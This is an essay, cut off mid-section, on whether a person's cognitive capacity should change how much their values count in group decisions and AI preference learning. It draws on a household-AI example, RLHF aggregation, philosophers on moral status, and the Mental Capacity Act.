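# Whether a person's cognitive capacity should affect how much their values count

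## What it means for a person's values to count

Many decisions bind several people who want different things. Countries settle them by election, households settle them by discussion, and some AI systems now settle smaller ones by inferring what people want from the choices they make. Each of these procedures needs a rule for whose values count and how much. That rule often depends on cognitive capacity, meaning how well a person understands, remembers, reasons and plans. As the risk researcher Seth Baum notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), election laws exclude children on the grounds that they lack the intellectual and moral capacity for reasoned judgments about candidates. Courts appoint guardians to make decisions for some adults with dementia or an intellectual disability. Developers of AI systems discard answers from people who fail a quality check.

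Cognitive capacity comes in degrees, differs from task to task and changes over time. Someone may be able to follow the plot of a film but not the terms of a phone contract, or may reason well one day and badly the next, after a night without sleep.

Suppose three people share a house. Ana keeps the accounts, Carla works from home, and Ben has an intellectual disability, a lifelong limitation in reasoning and everyday skills. Ben finds sums and long documents hard, and he has clear likes and dislikes. A household AI plans their shopping, budget and calendar, and learns from their choices how they want to live. They are wondering whether to get a dog. The AI shows each of them pairs of possible weeks, and each person picks the week they would rather have. For example, one week might have a dog to walk before breakfast, and the other might have quiet mornings and more money for a holiday.

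### Standing, weight and the last word

Ben has standing if his picks enter the calculation at all. His weight is how much his picks move the joint result compared with Ana's and Carla's. Legal capacity is separate from both. It is the power to hold rights and to have one's own decisions recognised by the law, and it determines whether Ben can sign the adoption papers at the animal shelter, or spend his own savings on a dog, without anyone else's signature.

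A person can have any of these without the others. Ben may have full legal capacity and still get no say in the house, because Ana has switched off his profile. Or a court may have appointed a guardian to manage his money, while his housemates give his wishes about the dog the same weight as their own. Ben's values can also count when he loses. If Ana and Carla vote against the dog and Ben votes for it, he loses two to one, but because he has standing, his vote would have decided the matter if the other two had disagreed.

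People's values are often given unequal weight. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, contrasts elections, which mostly follow "one person one vote", with markets, where wealthier people's values can count more. Giving everyone's values equal weight therefore needs an argument, just as giving some people's values less weight does.

Counting Ben's values also differs from counting his welfare. If the AI works out that a dog would get Ben walking every day and raises the dog's score for that reason, it serves his interests without learning anything about his values. Baum also distinguishes the two, because people do not necessarily value what is good for them and they value other things as well. Both differ from moral status, which a being has when others owe it consideration for its own sake. The dog plausibly has some moral status, though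 nobody would give it a vote in household decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that people with cognitive disabilities have long been the test case in debates about whether moral status depends on reasoning. One answer is that everyone above some threshold of ability has the same full status. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle how an AI should combine Ben's picks with Ana's.

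The word "capacity" is used in three senses. Cognitive capacity is a fact about how someone's mind works. Mental capacity, in law, is the ability to make a particular decision, as judged by a test. The same person might pass such a test for choosing where to live and fail one for taking out a loan. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) separates mental capacity, which it treats as a matter of decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights and duties. In most of the national reports the Committee had examined, states treated the two as the same, so people with weak decision-making skills lost the legal power to decide. The Committee holds that Article 12 of the UN disability convention forbids this. Someone who doubts that reading can still accept that a reason is needed to go from saying that a person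 decides poorly to saying that they may not decide.

### Values and beliefs about facts

Some of the questions about the dog are factual, such as what the vet will cost in a year, whether the lease allows pets, and whether Carla's allergy will flare up. The answers don't depend on what anyone in the house wants, and some people are better placed to give them. If Ana used to work at a vet's, the others have good reason to trust her estimate of the cost over Ben's. Other questions are about value, such as whether they want a dog and whether its company is worth giving up quiet mornings and part of the holiday money. Ana's years at the vet's don't make her a better judge of whether Ben wants a dog.

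The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a related distinction among raters, the people whose choices or ratings developers use to train an AI system. Some raters supply evidence from what they know, so a developer can reasonably prefer pharmacists for a question about a drug dose. Others have authority because they are a random or representative group of the population, and their answers can settle a dispute that no independent standard settles. Raters in a third role simply extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. Cognitive capacity is a good reason to choose one rater over another for the question about the drug dose. But where raters hold authority, removing the people who reason poorly makes the group less representative, which weakens its only claim to authority.

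People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they value, though. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers a path that runs left, wrongly believing that a robot leaving the map on the left will reappear on the right. A learning system that knows the true map, and assumes that the person knows it too, will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake. In the house, Ben might keep picking the weeks without a dog because he thinks that a dog would have to sleep in his room, and the AI would record that he dislikes dogs. Ana could make the same kind of mistake by misreading the lease, and someone who struggles with long documents may well make it more often.

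Marklund and Van Roy propose estimating what a person values together with how the person expects events to continue. They prove that, under two assumptions about how choices between short episodes relate to long-run preferences, this recovers the person's values even when the expectations are wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for temptation as well as false belief. In one example, an imaginary person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that allowed for temptation gave a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café, while one that didn't inferred a preference for donuts. The example illustrates that the option a person picks most often need not be the one the person values most, although 0.59 is not far above even odds and shifts with the program's starting assumptions about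 random error.

Preferences also carry less information than values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference as just an ordering of two options, which leaves out why one comes first. Ben and Carla might both pick the week with the dog, Ben for the company and Carla because she worries about burglars. If the landlord then installs an alarm, Carla may change her mind and Ben will not. An AI that has learned only their picks cannot predict this difference.

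### How an AI system learns from choices

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. Developers of chatbots use a form of it called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Coyne breaks into four steps:

1. Raters rank possible answers from the AI system.
2. Where several raters have judged the same answers, developers combine their verdicts.
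3. The results go into building a reward model, which can give any possible answer a score, including answers that nobody has rated.
4. Developers adjust the AI system so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

To fit the reward model, a program starts with rough scores, checks how well they predict the raters' choices, and adjusts them until the options people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Many versions include a rationality parameter, a number for how reliably a person's choices follow the assumed scores. The household AI could fit a model to the housemates' choices in the same way, then score a week it had never shown them, such as one that includes a cat.

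The standard method produces one score for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. That works well enough when people largely agree, but when they want different things, fitting the score combines their preferences under a rule that few people would recognise as a voting rule.

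Whether Ben's picks affect the dog's score depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose the AI shows all three housemates the same ten pairs, and Ben picks the dog every time while Ana and Carla never do. If the program pools all thirty picks, the dog wins a third of them, and its score is low but higher than it would be without Ben's picks. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI projects instead reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting. The dog then loses all ten comparisons, and the data are the same as if Ben hadn't wanted a dog either. Ben still had standing, because his pick would have decided any pair on which Ana and Carla split, but the data used to fit the reward model don't show that anyone disagreed.

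Developers can choose other rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats any AI whose decisions affect more than one person as a problem of social choice, the problem of making one decision for many people who want different things. It derives training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any one person or group, provided that a fixed list of features can express what each person gains or loses. A household AI trained this way could refuse any plan that would leave one housemate much worse off.

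### What designers must settle first

Baum divides the decisions behind any system that combines people's values into three kinds. Standing is about whose values are included, measurement is about how the system finds out what each person's values are, and aggregation is about how it combines them. How much weight each person's values get is part of aggregation.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because the decisions determine how the system would reach an answer. A group can vote on who gets to vote, but somebody has already decided who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In the house, suppose Ana wants to leave Ben out and Carla wants him in. If Ben votes on the question, he stays in, two to one. If he does not, the result is a tie, and whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule has decided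 it. The argument seems hard to escape, but it shows only that someone must choose a starting rule. It leaves open which rule is right and whether the people affected may revise it later. Choosing a training method does not settle the matter either. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that RLHF is compatible with both democratic approaches and epistocratic ones, which defer to those who know best.

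Measurement can make Ben's values count for less without anyone intending it. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watches her driving learns that she values speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire learns that she values saving energy. A questionnaire could misread Ben, who may stop to greet every dog in the street and then tick the wrong box on a crowded screen. Aggregation can do the same. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from each exchange with users, so the people who wrote to it most shaped it most, and it picked up their vulgarities. If the household AI updates itself every time someone speaks to it, Carla, who is home all day, will have far more influence than Ben.

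### Four ways to treat Ben's choices

The bluntest treatment is exclusion, in which the designers set a threshold and the AI ignores the picks of anyone who falls below it. Developers already do this to raters. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that raters could start live work only if their agreement with expert labels reached a set level. Coyne reports that OpenAI, for its InstructGPT model, treated less than 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers as a soft ground for rejection. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which presents a set of safety ratings for AI-made images, reports that raters were flagged if they failed attention checks, finished very fast or answered inconsistently, and that the flagged cases were then reviewed by hand. None of these checks is designed to measure cognitive capacity, but Ben could fail some of them while meaning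 every answer. It is unclear how common such screening is. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six AI model projects at five companies and found little detail on how they select raters.

Graded weighting includes everyone but lets some people's choices affect the result less. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that have no real opinion behind them, and they use inconsistency as the main warning sign. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This does not show that the new verdicts are closer to what people value, because consistent raters may hold different values. The recommendation also targets answers without a real opinion, which, as Ghafouri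 and colleagues say, sophisticated people give too. If Ben contradicts himself, he may have no view about dogs, or he may have a firm one but find the screen confusing.

Basing weight on cognitive sophistication itself is a bigger step. Baum notes that the argument for giving animals a smaller vote than humans would also give humans a smaller vote than any more sophisticated being with standing. If Ana used this argument to give Ben's values less weight, she could hardly object to a smarter housemate's values counting for more than hers.

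Under replacement, Ben nominally keeps his third of the say, but someone else decides how it is used. A guardian might answer for him according to his best interests, meaning what the guardian judges to be good for him. Or the AI might count its estimate of his idealised preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew about the vet's bills and reasoned better. Replacement is easy to miss because his standing and weight look unchanged. It changes how his values are measured and, where a court has appointed the guardian, his legal capacity too.

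Support leaves the decision with Ben but changes the conditions under which he makes it. Ana could explain the vet's bill as a number of cinema trips a month, the AI could show photographs instead of text, and the three of them could borrow a friend's dog for a weekend. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists such help, including trusted supporters, understandable information and recognition of unconventional ways of communicating. It also warns of undue influence, which may be a greater risk for people who rely on others to make decisions. Whoever chooses the photographs and the weekend can sway Ben's answer, for example by borrowing a friendly dog when the weather is good.

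## Whether equal moral status survives unequal reasoning ability

Ignoring Ben's picks, or giving them less weight than Ana's, would be easier to defend if Ben had a lower moral status than his housemates. Hardly any philosopher thinks he does, but it is hard to explain why his status isn't lower. Many people believe humans matter more than other animals because humans reason better, and humans do not all reason equally well.

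Philosophers call the moral status of ordinary adult humans "full moral status". It brings rights that other beings lack, though theories differ about which ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one theory may forbid ever using such a being as a mere means, while another allows it in certain emergencies.

### How reasoning ability puts equality in doubt

In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, the political philosopher Richard Arneson (1999) sets out an argument he finds in the work of the utilitarian Peter Singer about what could give a human a higher status than a dog. Being human seems a poor reason by itself. If people met aliens who looked like green slime but reasoned and made choices as humans do, it would be wrong to mistreat them just for belonging to another species. The higher status must then depend on some mental ability or set of abilities,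 such as reasoning, self-awareness or planning, which Arneson calls X.

Some people argue that a mental capacity gives humans higher moral status than animals. On any plausible account of that capacity, some animals have more of it than some humans. Jeremy Bentham observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. A defender of human superiority might reply that human and animal minds are too different to compare. But if they can't be compared, the capacity gives no reason to rank humans above dogs.

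Cognitive ability comes in degrees. If having more of it places humans above chimpanzees, it should apparently also place quick-witted humans above slow ones. Arneson finds this more troubling than the comparison with animals. His "Singer Problem" is to find a principle that ranks humans above other animals because of their cognitive abilities but still ranks all humans equally.

The comparison with animals casts doubt on the equal moral status only of people with very little of X, but the point about degrees affects everyone. It would give Ben lower status than Carla, and Carla lower status than Ana if Ana reasons a little better.

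### Singer, McMahan and Kittay on the most severe disabilities

Singer rejects the ranking and, on Arneson's account, holds that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. A being has an interest in whatever would make its life go better, so only beings with experiences have interests. If a rat's toothache would hurt slightly more than a child's, and a policy can prevent only one of them, it should prevent the rat's.

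Mental abilities still matter to Singer when they create or strengthen interests. A child, unlike a rat, can have an interest in learning arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Singer among the philosophers who give special importance to a being's awareness of itself as existing over time. A being with that awareness can care about its own future, which gives it a stronger interest in staying alive. Humans who never gain that awareness would have a weaker claim to go on living, though their pain would count as much as anyone's.

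In *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009), the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan recalls asking his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel outside the window. They name self-consciousness, planning, language and the ability to tell right from wrong, and he cannot remember anyone answering "because we are human". McMahan thinks the students are right. He then considers people he calls radically cognitively limited, whose overall psychological capacities and potential are no higher than those of a chimpanzee. He accepts that if they share the moral status of other humans, it cannot be because of higher capacities. He raises the possibility that they may permissibly be sacrificed for others in a wider range of cases than other people, but leaves the question open.

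McMahan's category is narrow. His earlier article, *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), concerns people who lack self-consciousness and hardly respond to their surroundings or to other people. A footnote limits its claims to impairments that are both severe and congenital. The later essay also excludes anyone who has had higher capacities or could develop them. The argument therefore does not cover Ben, an ordinary baby, or Ana if she gets dementia in old age.

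The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that any human can be shown to have the cognition of a nonhuman animal. McMahan quotes her as writing of this idea, "I do not know what that means". He replies that a seven-month-old fetus has less capacity than an adult chimpanzee for self-consciousness, understanding signs, social life and working out how to achieve goals. The fetus's brain normally continues to develop in small steps, he argues, but a genetic defect or an injury could permanently stop its development at that stage.

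This makes it likely that such people exist, but it doesn't identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that even direct tests can miss unusual forms of thinking, especially nonverbal ones. Relatives and carers report that they recognize more of a person's wishes and moods as they spend more time together. Kittay mentions people with severe limitations who clearly appreciate music, and McMahan replies that they may then fall outside his category. Since the category shrinks whenever evidence of ability turns up, a hospital or court could hardly apply it to a patient with confidence.

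McMahan thinks that traditional beliefs about animals need more revision than those about severely disabled people, so he is not mainly arguing that people should treat disabled humans worse. But if humans and animals with comparable minds had the same status, researchers could perform any experiment on those humans that they may perform on the animals. Most people find that abhorrent. Kittay holds that no argument should persuade anyone to give up the conviction that such experiments would be terribly wrong, while Singer gives convictions of this kind no authority of their own. Much of the dispute depends on this disagreement about method, which facts about anyone's abilities will not settle.

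### Thresholds and Rawls's range property

The usual way to protect equality among people who differ in reasoning ability is to set a threshold. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people have an equal claim to justice if they have two capacities to a minimum degree. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth wanting in life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, a steady disposition to act on what one takes to be fair.

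People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls bases equality on the fact of reaching the minimum. He calls this a range property, meaning one that everyone within a certain range has equally. He compares it to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the point at the centre. Everyone who reaches the minimum has the same full status, and further ability adds nothing to it. On a graded view, by contrast, status keeps rising with ability.

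Ben seems to pass this test, since he knows what kind of days he enjoys and would object if Ana always took the last slice of pizza. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who base full moral status on self-consciousness and practical reasoning generally accept that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have enough of both.

### Arneson's challenge

Arneson asks why ability should matter so much up to the threshold and not at all beyond it. He compares the view to one that bases moral status on height and puts everyone over six feet tall in the top class. If being taller is better, why shouldn't someone who is seven feet tall outrank someone who is just over six?

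Rawls doesn't say where his threshold lies, and Arneson sees no way to place it that isn't arbitrary. A vague threshold, with a wide grey area between the clear cases, would prevent a tiny difference in ability from producing a huge difference in status. But people just above the grey area would still differ greatly in ability from the most gifted, and vagueness doesn't explain why that difference has no effect on their status.

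Another strategy is to base equal status on an ability that people either have or lack. Followers of Kant might suggest the capacity to set oneself a goal, since a person who sets only simple goals still has it. Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself a goal three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is lunch. It has the capacity to set goals, yet that hardly seems enough to make it a person. We are impressed by persons' ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace and respond to the reasons for and against them, but people have this ability to different degrees. Basing equal status on conscience instead of intelligence doesn't help, because some people find it easier than others to do what they think is right, and Arneson suspects that even the ability to try varies.

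Rawls's own answer was that people with an unusually strong sense of justice just have one more natural gift, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano has made a similar suggestion about reasoning. Ana did nothing to deserve being born with a quicker mind than Carla's, so it should not raise her status. Giacomo Floris objects in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality* (2023) that reaching the threshold is also a matter of luck. If luck makes differences above the threshold irrelevant to status, it should also make the difference between being above and below it irrelevant.

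Christiano replies that crossing the threshold turns a being into something else, while someone who improves above it remains the same person. Floris responds by imagining a woman, Sara, who can weigh a wide range of moral considerations and plan her life in detail. In another possible world, she can grasp only a few principles and make simple choices, just enough to meet the threshold. Floris doubts that this second woman would still be Sara. Even if Floris is wrong, Christiano's reply makes equality depend on a disputed theory of personal identity. The appeal to luck therefore doesn't seem to answer Arneson.

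### Carter's answer: declining to measure

The political philosopher Ian Carter bases equality on how people should treat one another. In his *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), respecting people involves not acting on assessments of their basic abilities as agents once those abilities are above a minimum. He calls this opacity respect because it involves not looking inside a person. Carter accepts that people above the minimum still differ in ability. But on his view, giving Ana more say than Carla because Ana reflects more deeply on her life would fail to respect Carla.

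This gives the reason that was missing from Rawls's account, and it does not depend on whether abilities are a matter of luck. Floris thinks it has the right structure, since the explanation comes from an attitude that people owe one another. He adds that the attitude must be a fitting response to whatever gives a person status, must be basic enough to what people owe one another to support equality, and must not already assume that people are equal, or the argument would be circular.

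It is doubtful that opacity respect meets these conditions. Floris argues that it does not fit children, because adults have to look closely at what a child can do to teach and protect the child. The same difficulty may arise for adults who need help with decisions. To explain a vet's bill to Ben in a way that suits him, Ana has to notice what he finds hard. The philosopher Gabriel Wollner argues more generally that helping people often requires attention to the abilities they lack, and that a duty to help matters more than a duty to leave those abilities unexamined.

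Carter's defenders could narrow the duty so that Ana may assess Ben to help him but not to rank him. That seems right, but they would have to say what is wrong with ranking. If they answer that Ben is Ana's equal, they have assumed the equality that opacity respect was supposed to explain.

Another objection is that the duty would forbid ordinary judgments of ability, such as deciding who should keep the household accounts. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies by distinguishing two versions of his view. In the first, only the state owes people opacity respect. In the second, individuals owe it too, but only for people's basic abilities as agents, while the state must also overlook certain less basic ones. Either version presumably allows Ana to turn down Ben's offer to do the accounts, because arithmetic is not a basic ability of an agent. A drawback of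 the state-only version is that a private company could rank its customers by how well they reason without violating the duty.

Another problem with the threshold is that somebody has to check whether a person reaches it. Hardly anyone would think of checking Ana, but many people would want to check Ben, so the people nearest the threshold would face the most checks. One remedy is to presume that people are above it.

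The Stanford Encyclopedia develops a presumption of full moral status for every human being. People tend to underestimate anyone whose mind seems unusual, and mistakenly denying someone full status would harm that person terribly. Treating people as capable of ordinary human exchange can also help them become capable of it. Arneson considers a related defence of equality in general, that our judgments of one another's rationality are unreliable and prejudiced. He doubts that this explains everything people believe about equality. American constitutional law, for example, extends equal protection to people with severe dementia, although there is little doubt that their abilities have declined. The argument from error would also weaken as tests improved, whereas Carter's argument would not, because acting on an accurate measurement could still be disrespectful.

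### Status that does not depend on reasoning

Some philosophers base moral status on a capacity other than reasoning. Kittay proposes the capacity to give and receive love, Agnieszka Jaworska the capacity to value things, and others the capacity to communicate. These proposals grant status to more people, and many readers will find love a more appealing basis for equality than logic. But people also differ in how well they love. Arneson remarks that someone who falls far short of Einstein in intelligence may fall just as far short of Mother Teresa in affection. Some humans may also lack these capacities altogether, and some animals may have them.

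Another argument for equal status relies on actual relationships. A mother may have a duty to treat her severely disabled son as a full equal, and strangers may have to respect her duty without sharing it. This would give the son some protection while his mother is alive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he would lose it if his whole family died or abandoned him, which is when he would need it most.

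Accounts based on species avoid this. On one version, every human has full moral status, including those who cannot reason, because humans belong to a kind whose norm is to be rational. McMahan replies that rationality is only a statistical norm for humans. If the norm instead describes how humans are supposed to be, its defenders have built in a value judgment that they still need to justify. He also doubts that what some individuals are like could determine how others should be treated.

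The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has defended another version, on which humans have a strong reason to treat anyone born to humans as one of them. A visiting Martian would not have this reason. Arneson adds that morality normally permits partiality towards one's own group, but equality needs morality to require it. He imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia. It would be strange to tell this Martian that morality forbids saving the humans.

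A third group of philosophers, including Cora Diamond and Bernard Williams, rejects the search for a qualifying attribute or a neutral standpoint. Diamond starts from the concept of a human being, which already has moral content. When children learn what humans are, they learn that humans have names and that nobody eats them, even after they die. Nobody first classifies Ben as a member of *Homo sapiens* and then looks for a reason to respect him. This approach fits how people actually think, but it needs a way to tell insight from prejudice. Discussing a similar idea of Robert Nozick's, Arneson objects that an antisemite could equally claim to see Jews and non-Jews against different and inexpressibly complex backgrounds. Defenders can reply that racism conflicts with the rest of our moral practice, so criticism from within that practice is enough to condemn racism.

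Accounts that base moral status on being human have other problems, but they have a clear advantage in explaining why housemates like Ben and Ana are equals. Apart from some vagueness at the margins, being human does not come in degrees, so Ben and Ana are equally human. Defenders of these accounts therefore don't have to explain why the difference in their reasoning ability stops mattering above a certain point.

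The philosopher Anita Silvers doubts that the concept of moral status is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that both psychological and biological criteria neglect differences of degree and people's potential to develop, and exclude people without good reason. She would start with a scheme of social cooperation and try to include as many beings as possible, without deciding beforehand what they can do. Ana would then have to show why the household cannot find a way for Ben to take part, rather than Ben having to prove that he qualifies.

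The question about thresholds may return, because even a scheme designed to include as many people as possible must set a limit on whom it includes. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a comparable point in *Basic and Relational Equality* (2024) about theories that treat equality as mainly a matter of how people relate to one another socially. He argues that such ideals still need the basic equality of persons as their foundation.

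### Counting interests instead of ranking people

Utilitarians don't need a concept of moral status. They add up how far each option advances or harms everyone's interests, and an interest of a given strength and quality counts the same whoever has it. So they don't have to find a threshold of reasoning ability for equal status or explain why differences above it are irrelevant. Arneson once counted utilitarianism's lack of a robust principle of human equality against it, but came to see that lack as a real though not decisive advantage.

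Reasoning ability makes a difference only where it changes someone's interests. Carla may spend months looking forward to a holiday, so losing the money for it would deprive her of that anticipation as well as the week away. Ben may not think that far ahead, but he may enjoy the dog's company every day as much as anyone could, and then his enjoyment counts in full.

How equally people are treated when their interests are weighed depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, and pleasures differ only in amount, everyone's pleasure counts alike. If the highest intellectual achievements far outweigh all other satisfactions, the interests of people capable of them will nearly always take priority. Arneson points out that a genius may have richer interests than an average person, just as a person has richer interests than a baboon. If richer interests justify treating humans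 better than baboons, they should also justify treating the genius better than the average person.

Some might want to keep the utilitarian method of adding up interests but give human interests more weight. Arneson describes a view on which the interests of any being above a cognitive threshold get a bonus, so a child's pleasure in a sweet matters more than a monkey's equal pleasure. This brings back the Singer Problem, because the view's defenders must explain why the bonus doesn't keep growing as ability rises.

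A disability can even make a person's interests matter more. The Priority View, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Arneson imagines giving a holiday in Bermuda either to a badly off person with a mental illness or intellectual disability, or to someone who already has a good life. If both would gain the same, he finds it more urgent to give it to the badly off person. McMahan doubts that such principles extend to the radically cognitively limited, because the principles would then seem to extend to animals too. That doubt doesn't apply to Ben, so if his life were going worse than his housemates' lives, the Priority View would give his gains extra weight.

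Because people's interests and values can differ, a utilitarian total can also go against a vote. Suppose a dog would improve Ben's life by 10 units and make Ana's worse by 3 and Carla's by 4. A utilitarian would get the dog because the total is 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, even though the vote is two to one against it. If Carla's allergy raised her loss to 9, the total would be −2 and a utilitarian would not get the dog. Ben's choice between two weeks shows which he prefers, but not that a dog is worth 10 units to him.

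An AI that could estimate Ben's interests from his mood or his medical records might not need his picks. A utilitarian would usually have reason to ask him anyway, because people tend to know a lot about what they enjoy and because being ignored is unpleasant. But these reasons depend on the circumstances, so equal consideration of Ben's interests does not guarantee that his values count, let alone count equally.

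### What equal status implies for weight

A threshold view does not support giving less weight to the values of people with mild or moderate disabilities. Nearly all the philosophers in this debate place them above the threshold, where differences in reasoning do not affect status. A designer who accepts such a view therefore cannot justify giving Ben's picks half the weight of Ana's by claiming that he has a lower status. Accounts based on species or humanity lead to the same conclusion. McMahan's arguments about severe impairment do not justify the lower weight either, because he excludes people like Ben from them.

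David Gauthier's contractarianism does allow unequal consideration. It holds that moral rules are the constraints that self-interested people would find it rational to accept. Arneson observes that it avoids the Singer Problem because it does not require equal consideration. People with little to offer and little power to threaten receive little consideration. Ben might do badly under such rules, but a brilliant person with nothing to bargain with would too, so the rules do not reward cognitive capacity itself.

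To justify grading people by reasoning ability, one would need a graded view of moral status. Some philosophers, including David DeGrazia, have proposed that status varies with the attributes that ground it. This view avoids Arneson's question about the threshold, but a rule that used it to set voting weights could not single out Ben.

Suppose the household gave each person votes in proportion to a reasoning score, and Ben scored 2, Carla 4 and Ana 7. Ana's 7 votes would beat the others' combined 6, so she would decide every disagreement. Carla, who has no disability, would lose her say along with Ben. If a brilliant friend with a score of 14 moved in, that friend would outvote the other three combined. Ana's score, and with it her share of the votes, might also drop after a bad night's sleep. McMahan considers a more extreme case, in which genetically enhanced "posthumans" stand further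 above ordinary people than ordinary people stand above animals. He suggests that it might then be permissible to sacrifice an ordinary person for the posthumans' sake, much as he thinks it is now permissible to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a great many others.

Defenders of graded status could soften these results by making the differences in status small, but Carla would still count for less than Ana. They could also let status rise with ability only up to a ceiling. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds something like this view, giving all moral agents the same highest status and allowing degrees below it. But the ceiling is another threshold, and anyone who sets it so that Ana and Carla are equal has to explain why the differences between them don't matter when the difference between Carla and Ben does.

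Even if moral status came in degrees, that alone would not determine how much each person's values should count. Moral status mainly concerns what others may do to a being, such as kill it or experiment on it. It does not set each person's share of a group decision, such as one housemates make about a dog. Someone could think it is worse to kill a being with a richer mental life and still give every housemate one vote.

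Most people believe that a ten-year-old has full moral status, but few think this entitles the child to vote in a general election or sign a lease. Ben's equal status therefore does not prove that his picks must count equally in every decision. It does mean that anyone who wants to count them for less needs a reason other than his moral status, such as his inability, even with help, to do something the decision requires.

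## Capacity tests and decisions made for someone else

If Ben wants to sign the adoption papers for a dog, the shelter needs to know whether he has the mental capacity to make that decision. Lawmakers and judges have assessed capacity by looking at the person's diagnosis, the choice itself, or the reasoning behind it.

### Diagnosis, outcome and reasoning

Under the status approach, a diagnosis is enough to take away a person's power to decide. This makes the approach predictable and easy to apply, because a doctor's letter is sufficient evidence. But Ben's diagnosis doesn't show whether he understands what a dog costs, and many people without a diagnosis don't understand that.

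Under the outcome approach, people lose the power to decide when others think they have chosen badly. If Ben spent half his savings on a dog, a relative might take that as proof that he can't handle money, while Ana's friends would probably just call her extravagant for doing the same.

Under the functional approach, an assessor checks whether the person can understand and reason about the information needed for a particular decision. Of the three approaches, this comes closest to measuring cognitive capacity. Many countries use it, although the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects all three as grounds for taking away legal capacity.

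England and Wales use a functional approach to capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. As the judge Peter Jackson explains in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition, or merely from an unwise decision. This rules out both a pure status approach and a pure outcome approach.

The Act keeps part of the status approach, though. A person lacks capacity only if the inability to decide comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Suppose Ben and Carla both fail to understand the shelter's contract, Ben because of his disability and Carla because she has fallen for the dog and won't listen. Their reasoning may be equally poor, but only Ben could lack capacity. This rule stops the state from overriding people merely because they reason badly.

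It is unclear how slight the impairment can be. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor* (2026), the Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, considered the case of a woman with borderline intellectual functioning, meaning an IQ just above the usual range for intellectual disability. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) calls this a rare example of a judge closely examining whether what was essentially a low IQ was enough of an impairment.

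### The functional test on one decision

Ben starts with an advantage, because the Act presumes that he has capacity. Anyone who disagrees has to show that he more likely than not lacks it, after taking all practicable steps to help him decide. A shelter worker who read out a twelve-page contract and then quizzed him on it would not have tested him fairly. She would need to try a shorter explanation, perhaps with photographs. An assessor would then consider four abilities:

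1. Ben must understand the relevant information. He needs to grasp that a dog eats and needs walking every day, that vets charge money, and that the dog may live for ten years or more. He doesn't need to follow every clause.
2. He must retain the information long enough to decide. Forgetting it the following week doesn't count against him.
3. He must use or weigh the information. He might say that he would give up the cinema to pay for dog food. If he can repeat what the food costs but answers every question about paying for it with "dogs are nice", he may fail here.
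4. He must communicate his decision, by speech or by any other means, such as signing or pointing at pictures.

Someone who cannot do one of these things lacks capacity for that decision. The ability to use or weigh information is especially hard to judge, because an assessor can mistake unusual values for poor reasoning. Ben might understand that a dog will use up his holiday money and still care more about the dog. An assessor who would never make that trade may conclude that he hasn't weighed the cost, and would then be judging his capacity by what he chose, as the outcome approach does.

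For any one decision, capacity works much like Rawls's range property. Jackson notes that an adult with capacity has an absolute right to refuse medical treatment, however unwise the refusal. Someone who barely passes the capacity test has the same right as someone who passes easily, but someone who barely fails loses the final say.

Arneson's question about thresholds of moral status also applies to capacity tests, but the law has a practical answer that theories of moral status lack. A surgeon either operates or doesn't, so someone must have the final say, and it can't be divided in proportion to ability. That answer doesn't settle how much a person's wishes should count once someone else is deciding.

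### Best interests and substituted judgment

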